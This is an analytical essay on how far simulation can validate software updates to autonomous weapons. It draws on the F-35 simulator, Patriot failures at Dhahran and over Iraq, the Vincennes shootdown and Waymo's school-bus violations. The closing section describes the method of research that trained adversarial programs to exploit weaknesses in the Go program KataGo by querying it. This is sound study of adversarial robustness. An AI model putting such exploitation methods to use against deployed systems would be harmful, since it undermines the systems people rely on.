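After a million simulated runs without a failure, the 3/n bound puts the simulated failure rate below 3 in a million. The missed-failure rate has to come from matched trials. If the navy has made 300 of them, choosing situations in proportion to how often they occur in operation, and has found no missed failure, the same bound gives 3/300, or 1 per cent. The limit on the real failure rate is therefore 1.0003 per cent. A billion simulated runs would lower it only to 1.0000003 per cent.

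Each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the navy can be only 90 per cent confident in their sum. For 95 per cent confidence, the limit rises to about 1.2 per cent.

Lowering the bound on the missed-failure rate takes live trials. At four a day, 300 trials take 75 days. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the navy would need 30,000 trials, which would take more than 20 years. Schmidt and Guertin say that the value of a simulation depends entirely on its fidelity, and here the time needed to prove fidelity quickly becomes a tighter limit than computing power.

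If the system passed all 300 live trials, the case for simulation is even weaker, because those trials alone would show that the real failure rate is below 1 per cent. The million simulated runs would add nothing to that claim, though they might still be worth making because they could reveal faults for the developers to correct. Nor would agreement with the live trials show that the simulator works, since a broken simulator that always reported a pass would also have agreed with all 300.

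Trials in which the system fails are more informative about the simulator. Suppose the old version failed 20 of the 300 trials, and the simulator predicted all 20 failures. The navy can then be 95 per cent confident that the simulator misses fewer than 14 per cent of such failures. If the developers correct the causes and the new version passes a million simulated runs, they can claim that its real failure rate is about 1 per cent or less, even though it has never been to sea. Live trials of the old version could not have supported that claim, because it failed about 7 per cent of them. The claim depends on the simulator being as accurate for the new version as it was for the old one.

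The 1 per cent limit also leaves out encounters too dangerous to stage, such as the one with the crewed helicopter whose transponder is not working. If one encounter in 50 is of this kind, the simulator could in principle be wrong about all of them, which would raise the limit to about 3 per cent.

### Component tests and physical knowledge

Engineers can reasonably object that they know far more than 300 results. They can test each part of the simulator separately, and much more often than they can stage an attack. Suppose they make these comparisons and find no serious difference between any part and its model:

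| Part | Comparisons | Bound on serious differences |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 100,000 recorded tracks | 0.003 per cent |
| Identification signal | 30,000 queries | 0.01 per cent |
| Gun movement | 10,000 recorded movements | 0.03 per cent |

If each encounter uses every part once, and a missed failure requires at least one part to differ seriously from its model, the missed-failure rate is at most the sum, 0.043 per cent. This is 23 times lower than the bound from the 300 trials.

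The second assumption may be false, because parts can affect one another. For example, firing the gun may shake the mast and blur the radar picture. Engineers who recorded radar tracks with the gun silent, and gun movements with the radar off, would find both models accurate. They need trials of the whole system to find the fault, because it occurs only when the gun and radar work together. The component tests must also match the conditions of use, since even a hundred thousand tracks recorded in a calm summer give little evidence of how the radar performs in winter storms.

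Physical knowledge also helps by showing how large an error could be. Suppose that in 300 matched trials, the simulated and real interception times typically differ by 0.4 seconds and never by more than 1.5. In a simulated run, the ship stops a drone six seconds before it would have hit. The real drone would get through only if the simulator's error were at least 15 times its typical size.

The trials alone show only that errors above 1.5 seconds happen less than 1 per cent of the time. To rule out an error of six seconds, engineers have to know something about what causes such errors. They may know that no fault in the gun's motors could delay it that long without setting off an alarm. They have no similar knowledge of a trained classifier, which might recognise a drone at once against a grey sky but never against a sunset.

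The objection therefore holds best for parts whose workings engineers understand and can measure, such as the flight of a shell. It is much weaker for the choice of targets, which depends on classifiers, people and the behaviour of whatever is approaching. The lowered threshold mainly affects the choice of targets.

### Why an update reopens the question

The old system ignored everything slower than 200 metres per second, so nobody had much reason to check how the simulator modelled slow objects. Simulated helicopters could have given much steadier radar tracks than real ones without changing the old version's results. The new version makes decisions about those tracks, so the same error can now hide an attack on a helicopter. All 300 matched trials may have used fast targets, in which case the navy has none for the behaviour that the update changes.

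An update that changes what the system does can also take the simulator into conditions where it is untested or inaccurate. If a new version lets the gun fire at targets five kilometres away, when it used to wait until they were within two, the simulator must predict the flight of shells over distances where nobody has compared it with real firings. If a new module makes a drone turn harder, the drone may reach speeds and angles at which the model of its wings is wrong.

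When both versions run in the same simulator, its errors cancel out in the comparison as long as the versions do the same things. Where they act differently, an error can affect one version and not the other, and those are the scenarios the comparison is meant to judge.

A new version can also learn to depend on an error in the simulator. Suppose simulated drones fly at exactly constant speed because the simulator uses a simple model of them, while simulated helicopters speed up and slow down a little. A neural network trained in this simulator could learn to tell the two apart by that difference alone. It would classify them perfectly in simulation, but at sea, where wind changes the speed of drones too, it could mistake drones for helicopters and let them through.

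Simulator errors can inflate the score of the chosen setting even when no one trains a network. Suppose developers try 1,000 settings, all of which would stop 90 per cent of real drones, and the simulator's errors typically raise or lower each score by one percentage point. The best setting will score about 93 per cent, and the extra three points will come entirely from simulator errors in its favour. Held-back scenarios protect against overfitting to a particular scenario set, but they don't prevent this inflation, because they run in the same simulator and contain the same errors.

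The navy can reduce this problem by recording the speeds, ranges and manoeuvres in its matched trials. After each update, a computer can list the simulated runs in which the new version acted outside the recorded values. If many of those runs involve slow objects, the navy knows to run live trials with slow targets next. Sixty trials with slow uncrewed targets would take 15 days. If they revealed no missed failures, the navy could claim that the rate of missed failures for such targets is below 5 per cent. This is a weak claim, but without those trials the navy would have no basis for any claim about such targets.

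### Measured gaps and learned simulators

The size of a gap between simulation and reality depends on what engineers measure and for how long. If a simulated drone's acceleration is 0.1 metres per second squared too high, its position is wrong by 5 metres after ten seconds and by 180 metres after a minute. A drone that steers towards a fixed point would correct most of that error, so the verdict might not change. But a much smaller error can change the verdict if the system is close to a limit. In the Guardrails tests, the force on the X-62A slightly exceeded its limit, even though the simplified model had ruled this out. The navy should therefore measure gaps in the verdicts as well as in positions and forces.

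Developers can try to narrow the gap by training a neural network to serve as part of the simulator. The network learns from recordings to predict what the radar will show, or how an aircraft will move, a moment later. It can learn details that nobody knows how to write as equations, such as the constantly changing echoes from a rough sea.

A learned simulator has particular trouble with updates because it is trained on recordings of the old version. In those recordings the ship fired only at fast missiles, so they contain no example of how a helicopter pilot reacts to gunfire. When the new version fires at a helicopter, the network may simulate a helicopter that behaves partly like a missile. Testing the network on recordings left out of its training would not expose this fault if they too came from the old version.

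Errors can also build up, because the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If the error grows by 2 per cent at each step, an error of one metre becomes more than seven metres after 100 steps.

A model trained on recordings does not necessarily learn physics. Huo and colleagues tested a video model that did no better than guessing at telling possible events from impossible ones. That model was not built to test weapons, but the result is a reason to check a learned simulator against basic physical laws before trusting it in situations its recordings don't cover. Engineers could also keep using equations for the motion of ships and shells, and use learned models only for things like sea echoes, for which they have no good equations.

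### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 programme shows how long it can take to validate a simulator for a complicated weapon. *Joint Simulation Environment*, a US Navy briefing (Smith, 2018), reports that testers could not run a significant share of the required tests on open-air ranges, and could no longer infer what would happen across a theatre of war from fights between a few aircraft. In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots sit in replica cockpits inside domes and can face thousands of simulated aircraft, ships, missiles and ground units. Its initial design had separate models of the jet's radar, infrared sensors, communications, identification system and aerodynamics, as well as detailed models of 17 surface-to-air missile systems.

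The programme first planned to use a different simulator, VSim, which Lockheed Martin was to build. According to the fiscal 2015 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 JSF*, the programme failed to deliver VSim despite eight years of planning and $250 million in extra funding after a restructuring in 2010. DOT&E blamed poor leadership by both the programme office and the contractor. It had warned in an earlier edition that the programme might never validate VSim for the missions it was meant to test. In August 2015 the programme abandoned VSim for the government-led Joint Simulation Environment, which DOT&E predicted would not be ready in time either.

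The programme expected to finish in 2017. Over the next six years the date slipped by almost a year every year, according to the fiscal 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. Validation meant comparing the simulator's components, and the simulator as a whole, with F-35 flight-test data. In May 2021, independent reviewers from three research institutions concluded that the project needed more money and staff. At one point the programme moved the simulator to its office for training systems. A simulator can be useful for training pilots without being accurate enough to judge an aircraft, and DOT&E found the move concerning because this simulator still had to be accurate enough for scored tests.

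DOT&E reported that by October 2022 the accrediting official had rated 74 per cent of the component packages as likely to pass, and the team had moved on to checking that the models worked correctly together. The team had only two known deficiencies left that it had to fix before the trials, but DOT&E expected the remaining checks to reveal more.

An executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. It still fell short of its requirements in 65 known ways, some in its models of the F-35 and of the threats. DOT&E reviewed the testers' plans to work around these deficiencies and judged that the trials would be adequate. Pilots then completed all 64 scored trials that month: 11 in defence against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The last took place on 21 September, according to the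 Air Force's operational test centre, AFOTEC. These trials made up 42 per cent of all mission trials in the F-35's initial operational testing, which had been on hold for them since pilots finished the open-air trials in June 2021.

By the end of that month the manufacturer had built 628 F-35s for the US services, not counting those assigned to development testing. Schmidt and Guertin's figure of more than 1,000 presumably includes aircraft for other countries.

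A count of 65 deficiencies is little help in judging how far to trust the results, since one deficiency might affect every missile shot and another only the colour of a display. It would be more useful to know how often simulated and real flights ended differently, but DOT&E's public accounts of the accreditation do not give that figure, and the office's full assessment of the F-35 is classified. If all 64 trials had succeeded, they would put the failure rate in simulation below about 5 per cent, before any allowance for missed failures.

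The F-35 programme now wants to use the simulator for new software releases. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, a joint Air Force and Navy organisation took over the environment and threat models after the 2023 trials, while the F-35 office kept responsibility for the aircraft model. This division should help with updates, because the aircraft model can change while the rest stays the same. Testers still have to check that the new aircraft model works correctly with the old environment.

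The simulator lags far behind the software. Release 30R08 first flew in December 2021. Engineers began to install the matching aircraft model in the simulator in August 2024 and planned to complete its accreditation in fiscal 2026. A year later, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, they had moved the date to early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, almost five years after the first flight. They planned to deliver an initial version sooner, with limited regression testing but without the validation that operational tests require. A second site, at Nellis in Nevada, is due to have the same accredited model by September 2027.

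Over roughly the same period, the developers produced at least 13 versions of 30R08 instead of the planned three. In fiscal 2025, operational testers filed 17 reports of deficiencies in it, six in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. An accredited simulator might have caught some of these regressions, but only if its aircraft model had been updated to match the software. DOT&E wants the programme to pay for a new aircraft model with every release. At the time of its report, the programme had contracted for only one after the release due the following year, which DOT&E called unacceptable.

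The F-35's developers had earlier hoped to fly less by testing more in Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations. By 2021 that plan had not succeeded, because those facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the number and complexity of targets. A navy that updates its ships every few weeks has much less time than the F-35 programme had. It can't accredit a whole simulator again for each version, so it has to decide in advance which changes leave the earlier validation intact. Correcting a label on a display clearly leaves it intact, but the lowered threshold doesn't, because it makes the ship's decisions depend on slow objects, which the earlier validation did not need to cover.

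## Conditions and interactions missing from the scenario set

Even an accurate simulator can only test the situations that developers give it. Premise 5 is that these situations include all the conditions that matter at sea. In several well-documented accidents, developers had missed conditions that mattered. A weapon ran for longer than anyone had planned, or several parts that worked as intended combined to cause a disaster.

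### Rare values and missing conditions

Suppose the navy's scenario generator gives each helicopter either a working or a dead transponder, and dead ones appear in one encounter in 10,000. Enough runs will probably cover this rare case. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 30,000 runs will include a dead transponder, and a million runs would include about 100.

An allied helicopter may instead have a working transponder that replies with a code the ship's crew has not loaded. If the generator has no setting for this, the chance of drawing it is zero in every run, and it is still zero after a billion runs. Let *u* be the share of real encounters that contain some condition the generator cannot produce. In the worst case the system fails in all of them, so even with a perfect simulator, *n* clean runs show only that

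real failure rate ≤ 3/n + u

If *u* is one in 1,000, the limit is 0.1003 per cent after a million clean runs and just over 0.1 per cent after a billion. The navy needs data from outside the simulator to estimate *u*. If it checked 3,000 recorded encounters and found that the generator could have produced all of them, *u* would be below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the recordings might omit the condition too, for instance if nobody noted how long the ship's computer had been running.

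Sometimes a parameter is in the generator but its range is too narrow. Developers might vary the time since the last restart from zero to 12 hours, although crews at sea leave the system on for a week. More runs don't help here either, but the range is easy to widen once somebody notices the problem.

Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain when a few well-chosen tests can substitute for testing every case. Testers must know which parameters matter, and there must not be too many of them. Performance must change smoothly between the tested points, or testers must know in advance where it changes abruptly. Car tyres meet these conditions because engineers understand the physics of rubber on wet asphalt. Autonomous systems generally don't, because testers have no comparable theory for predicting which inputs will matter. Tate and Sparrow therefore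 want tools that search for problems in both simulated and live tests. In simulation, however, a search can vary only the parameters built into the simulator.

### A hundred hours at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire, because an error in its software made it look for the missile in the wrong place.

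The US Army designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery was supposed to move often, operating for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf it stayed in one place, sometimes for days, and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), in which GAO, Congress's auditor, investigated the failure.

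When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed signals only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, like 1/3 in decimals. The computer cut it off after 23 binary digits, which made it too small by one part in about a million (2⁻²⁰). The error in the clock therefore grew with every hour since the last restart:

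| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

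The computer scientist Robert Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone doesn't explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses. If the two recorded times are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels roughly two millimetres.

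The explanation, according to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, is that programmers had already tried to improve the clock. While adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted time more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract an old, inaccurate time from a new, accurate one. After 100 hours, two pulses a second apart would give

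- with the old conversion in both places: 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds
- with the new conversion in only one: 360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The failure was therefore a regression caused by an incomplete improvement. The old code had worked because two errors cancelled, just as the invented ship's old speed threshold had protected helicopters by accident. Skeel attributes his account to "further inquiries" without naming his informants, and the GAO report does not mention the missing insertions. But his account fits the size of the error and explains why the rounding mattered.

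A developer who tested the updated software by restarting the simulated computer before each ten-minute attack would have missed the fault, because the gate is only about a metre off after ten minutes. A million such runs would simulate 19 years of operation, but in every run the clock error would have had at most ten minutes to build up.

A single run with the clock set to start at 100 hours would have exposed the error. A metamorphic test would also have exposed it, by checking that the system tracks the missile equally well in two scenarios that differ only in the hour at which the attack begins. A developer could write this test without knowing about binary fractions, but would have to think of varying the hour.

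The Army found the fault two weeks before the attack, when it received Israeli field recordings on 11 February showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but officials did not do this calculation. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for that long. US commanders had no recordings of their own because they feared that the portable recorders might shut the system down.

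Officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long. Crews could have cleared the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took time to arrange.

Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the soldiers might have died even if the software had worked. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

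### Friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were much better at stopping ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged at least eight of these engagements successful. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery but caused no casualties. A check that counted only missiles stopped would have rated the system excellent despite these incidents.

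The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Its descent looked to the Patriot computer like an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several parts of the defence contributed:

| Part | What it did | What a scenario needed to include |
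|---|---|---|
| Missile classification | Matched the aircraft's descent to broad criteria based on missiles from around the world | A friendly aircraft coming in to land |
| Encrypted identification | Received no reply, probably because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning | A transponder that fails without the aircrew knowing |
| Unencrypted identification | Offered no second check, because the battery had not loaded the codes | Missing codes |
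| Communications | Left the crew dependent on a radio relay, because the battery's own equipment was still in transit | A battery cut off from the wider picture of the airspace |
| Patriot crew | Followed the rules and fired, with about a minute to decide | Operators trained to react quickly and trust the system |

Removing one cause might have prevented the loss. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented it, and if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command, in an investigation summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), also blamed the failed identification signal and found that the crew had followed procedure.

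A developer who assumes that these conditions are independent could underestimate how often they coincide and dismiss the combination as too unlikely to test. The British inquiry believed that the poor communications might have made it harder for the battery to obtain the codes. If the aircraft's path, the silent transponder, the missing codes and the poor communications each occurred in one encounter in 20, independently, all four would coincide in one encounter in 160,000. If poor communications always left the battery without the codes, but the conditions were otherwise independent, all four would coincide in one encounter in 8,000.

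The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The tests, however, had apparently not reproduced the whole situation in which the batteries would operate. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, for which a largely automatic system makes sense. But in Iraq, about 60 Patriot units had only nine enemy missiles to deal with and some 41,000 friendly flights overhead.

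The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two losses would be a rate of one in a million. A test with 10,000 friendly aircraft in realistic conditions would have had only a 1 per cent chance of producing even one such loss. Testers would have been much more likely to find one if they had started with scenarios that included the silent transponder and the missing codes.

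The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was lost over central Iraq on 2 April, and this time the batteries affected one another. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, reports that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". A simulation of one battery could not produce such a track, however many aircraft it included.

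Each battery's report also made the operators more confident in the other's. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, one battery reported a missile, the command centre accepted the report, and a second battery then reported a missile. If two radars each report a false missile once in 1,000 passes and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same pass once in a million passes. But if the same interference affects both, they may agree almost every time one of them is wrong, in which case the second report adds almost no information.

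After the Tornado was lost, commanders also tried to make the system safer by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before firing, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

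The change of procedure was in effect an update to the team, and it gave a routine order a new consequence. To reveal this problem, a simulation would have had to include at least two radars, the batteries' automatic mode, the new standby procedure and an officer who gave the order without remembering the mode.

Some of these situations can be reproduced in tests. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of later Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators met something they had not trained for. Friendly fire has also occurred outside Patriot. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some systemic.

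### Old and new versions in the same force

A navy can rarely update all its ships at once, so for days or months some ships run the old version while others run the new one. Each version may work well when every ship in the fleet runs it, but fail when ships running different versions operate together.

Suppose two ships, A and B, share the defence of a convoy. Under the old version, A shoots at whatever comes from the north and B at whatever comes from the south. The new version gives each target to the nearest ship. Now A has the new version and B the old one:

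| Missile | Both old | Both new | A new, B old |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the north, nearer to B | A fires | B fires | Nobody fires |
| From the south, nearer to A | B fires | A fires | Both fire |

Developers who compared an all-old fleet with an all-new one would find that both engaged every missile. Only the mixed fleet leaves a missile unengaged. It also wastes ammunition on the second missile, and the log might record that as a success.

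Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn that systems once tested in isolation now depend on one another, so a mismatched interface can affect a whole force. They argue this mainly from the structure of modern forces and do not measure how often it happens. A possible example dates from 1988, long before frequent updates, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. One reconstruction, described in *Machine Failing*, suggests that the ship's Aegis system replaced its own track number for the airliner with a number entered by another ship, USS Sides. When the crew asked about the old number, it by then belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. This could explain why several people reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

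Both ships may have been using the numbers as their software was designed to use them. Only a simulation that included both ships, and had them track the same aircraft, could have shown the confusion. This reconstruction is disputed, and the Vincennes crew may simply have misread falling distance as falling altitude.

The number of possible combinations of old and new versions doubles with each ship, so 12 ships have 4,096, too many to test thoroughly. If the navy updates the ships in a fixed order, only 13 can occur, from none updated to all 12. Running 10,000 scenarios for each would take 130,000 runs, or under four hours on 600 computers if a run still took a minute. The plan would have to change whenever a ship broke down or joined from another fleet.

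Developers can also install the new rule on every ship but leave it switched off until all of them are ready. This avoids a mixture of old and new rules if the ships switch together, although a ship that misses the message to switch will keep using the old rule. The approach is less practical when an update also replaces hardware. In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected Patriot to absorb parts of its planned successor gradually over about ten years, and it recommended keeping the existing system robust while engineers proved and integrated each new component.

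### Operators who learned the old version

An operator learns from experience when to trust a machine. An update can make the machine more accurate overall but introduce mistakes in situations where the operator no longer checks for them.

Suppose a ship's old classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 radar tracks, all of them in heavy rain. The watch officer has learned to check every track in rain on camera and to trust the classifier otherwise. If those checks are perfect, the officer and classifier together make no mistakes. The new classifier mislabels 50 tracks, 20 in rain and 30 in clear weather at dusk. The officer still checks only the tracks in rain, and so catches those 20 mistakes but misses the other 30. The classifier's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent, but the officer and classifier together now make 30 mistakes instead of none.

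Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed in experiments that people working with an AI adviser could do worse after an update that made the adviser more accurate, if the update introduced errors that conflicted with their experience. They measured this conflict with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

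In the ship example, the old classifier labels 900 tracks correctly. If the new one gets all of these right except the 30 at dusk, its compatibility is 870/900, or about 97 per cent. This score equals one minus the negative flip rate, provided the rate is calculated only over cases the old version got right. But a user who trusts the machine in those cases may be harmed more by a new error than the average suggests. In this example, the 30 dusk tracks, about 3 per cent of the 900, account for all the team's mistakes.

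Bansal and colleagues also retrained models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Ordinary retraining did not reliably produce compatible updates. Penalizing new errors during training helped, but sometimes reduced accuracy. A navy would accept that tradeoff more readily for a classifier that officers use every day than for one that works without them.

Military experience suggests that officers may be slow to relearn. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* recounts that the US Navy's review criticised designers who add automation without considering people already skilled with older equipment. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends that designers of systems likely to be upgraded keep their approach consistent and clearly explain any departure to existing users.

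If an update only moves a button, explaining the change to the officer who uses the system may be enough. It is harder to explain how a retrained classifier's mistakes have changed, because the developers may not know. They could list for the officer the situations where the old and new versions disagreed in simulation, but the list would omit any situation missing from the scenario set.

Success can also weaken supervision. Hawley says that after the 1991 war the US Army became too confident in Patriot's automatic mode and reduced its crews' training and experience. A general later described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If an update reduces false alarms from one a day to one a month, the machine improves, but the crew gets about one-thirtieth as much practice at rejecting them. Hawley's evidence comes largely from his own long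 experience with one system, so it does not show how much the automation itself weakened supervision.

Developers can test the whole team by putting real officers in the simulator with the new version. The officers should have months of experience with the old one, because newly trained officers wouldn't make mistakes out of old habit. They also shouldn't be able to predict the encounters. At sea trials of Aegis before the Vincennes shootdown, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to begin when other aircraft left. Twenty officers handling 50 encounters each would produce 1,000 results, enough to reveal the 30 mistakes at dusk but far too few to rule out rare mistakes.

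### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke this rule in 2025, and the company had to change its software more than once. This civilian case is useful because a school district and two federal agencies examined it in public.

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation in October. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle that hid the bus's lights and stop arm. The company said it had already made improvements and would make more.

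In November, the school district in Austin, Texas, told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses 19 times since the school year began in August. At least five of these violations happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo completed another update in mid-November, and in December it issued a formal recall of about 3,000 cars, which consisted of the software change. The district reported more violations after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry.

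The first correction had not solved the problem, though the updates may still have made the cars safer. There were fourteen violations between mid-August and the end of October, about 1.3 a week, and five in the first three weeks of November, about 1.7 a week. These counts are too small to establish whether the rate went up or down, particularly without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

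The rule "stop for a school bus with flashing lights" covers many situations. The bus may be facing the car or turned sideways. A van may hide the stop arm, or the lights may change from yellow to red when the car is already alongside. A correction for the angle seen in the Atlanta video could pass every scenario based on that video and still fail in another of these situations. The public record does not show whether Waymo left the Austin situations out of its scenario sets, included them but modelled them badly, or judged them by the wrong rule. The Waymo case is therefore weaker evidence about missing conditions than the Patriot cases.

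### Which precautions would have helped

Developers can look for missing conditions by studying incident records, asking experts how the system could fail, running simulations for a long time, and releasing updates in stages. These are reasonable replies to the claim that a scenario set can never be complete, and each would have helped in some of the cases:

| Case | Incident records | Expert hazard analysis | Long simulated runs | Staged release |
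|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock, 1991 | Yes, and they did | Probably | Yes | Only if a test battery ran all day |
| Tornado, 2003 | In part, from exercises | Probably | No | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | In part, from the earlier loss | Yes for the new procedure, less likely for the false track | No | Unlikely |
| School buses, 2025 | Yes, after the first violations | In part | No | Yes, but slowly |

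Incident records reveal conditions that nobody has to imagine first, but they come after the event and help only if people act on them. The Israeli recordings arrived early enough to have saved the soldiers killed at Dhahran, and the identification system's poor results were known long before the Tornado took off. In both cases, better use of existing information would have helped more than running more simulations.

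An expert who examined the Patriot's move to permanent positions in the Gulf could have asked what would change if a battery never shut down. Before the 2003 losses, an expert could have listed the ways a friendly aircraft might resemble a missile. Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence in 1992, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hindsight probably influenced the investigator's judgment, but Hawley gave the warning 11 years before the accidents. The false track would have been harder to foresee, because an expert would have needed to know how neighbouring radars interfered with each other.

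For ordinary software, engineers can start from an unwanted outcome and work backwards to the conditions that would cause it. Tate and Sparrow point out that this may be impossible if one of the steps is the output of a neural network, because engineers generally can't work out which inputs would produce that output. Engineers could still ask what would happen if the network were wrong, even if they don't know when it would be wrong.

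A staged release exposes an update to conditions that nobody modelled, but a small first stage rarely encounters them. If Waymo had installed its correction on a tenth of its Austin cars, and those cars had kept passing buses at the earlier rate, the company would have waited almost eight weeks on average for the first violation. At Dhahran, further delay would only have left crews with the faulty version for longer. Every staged release also creates a mixed fleet, in which new faults can appear.

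The navy can estimate how much it is still missing by sorting its recorded encounters into kinds. A standard statistical estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet seen:

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters

If 2,000 recorded encounters include 12 kinds that appeared only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet recorded is about 12/2,000, or 0.6 per cent. A force that has ten encounters a day should then expect a new kind about every 17 days. The estimate depends on how finely the navy divides encounters into kinds, and it assumes that the sea, the traffic and the enemy have not changed since the recordings.

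## Opponents who change their behaviour after the update

An enemy, unlike the weather, can respond to a software update. Suppose the navy lowers the ship's speed threshold to 40 metres per second, and the enemy loses ten drones in a row. An eleventh, with a weak engine, gets through at 38 metres per second. The enemy then slows all its drones to 38, and the ship ignores them again. The new version may have stopped every drone in a million simulated runs, but all those drones flew at 50. In this case Premise 6, that opponents go on behaving as modelled after release, is false.

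### Average case and worst case

Let f(v, s) be the probability that version *v* fails in situation *s*, and p(s) the share of the scenario set that consists of that situation. The scenario set estimates

average failure rate of v = sum over all s of p(s) × f(v, s)

The developers fix p(s) before release. An opponent who knows the system's weaknesses can choose the situation instead, so the relevant quantity becomes

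worst-case failure rate of v = the largest f(v, s) among the situations the opponent can bring about

Suppose drones can approach the ship by 1,000 equally common paths, and the new version stops them on 999 but always fails on the other one. Its average failure rate in simulation is 0.1 per cent, but its worst-case failure rate is 100 per cent. If the enemy sent ten drones a day along random paths, about four would get through in a year. If the enemy instead tried the paths one after another, it would find the weak one after about 500 attacks on average, or 50 days. If it then kept using that path, every drone would get through, more than 3,100 by the end of the year.

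Simulation runs without failures only put an upper limit on the average failure rate, so they can miss the single weakness an enemy needs. A low average still helps because it makes a weakness harder to find. If *k* of *N* attack paths are weak and the enemy tries them in random order, the first success comes on average at attack (N + 1)/(k + 1). With nine weak paths out of 1,000, that is about attack 100. Repairing eight of them would raise it to about 500. But an enemy who can learn from near misses, or practise on a copy of the system, needs far fewer real attacks.

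### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest evidence of this difference comes from Go, a board game in which two players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free Go program, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo.

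Each attacking program started by playing at random against a fixed, early version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's neural network for its move in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

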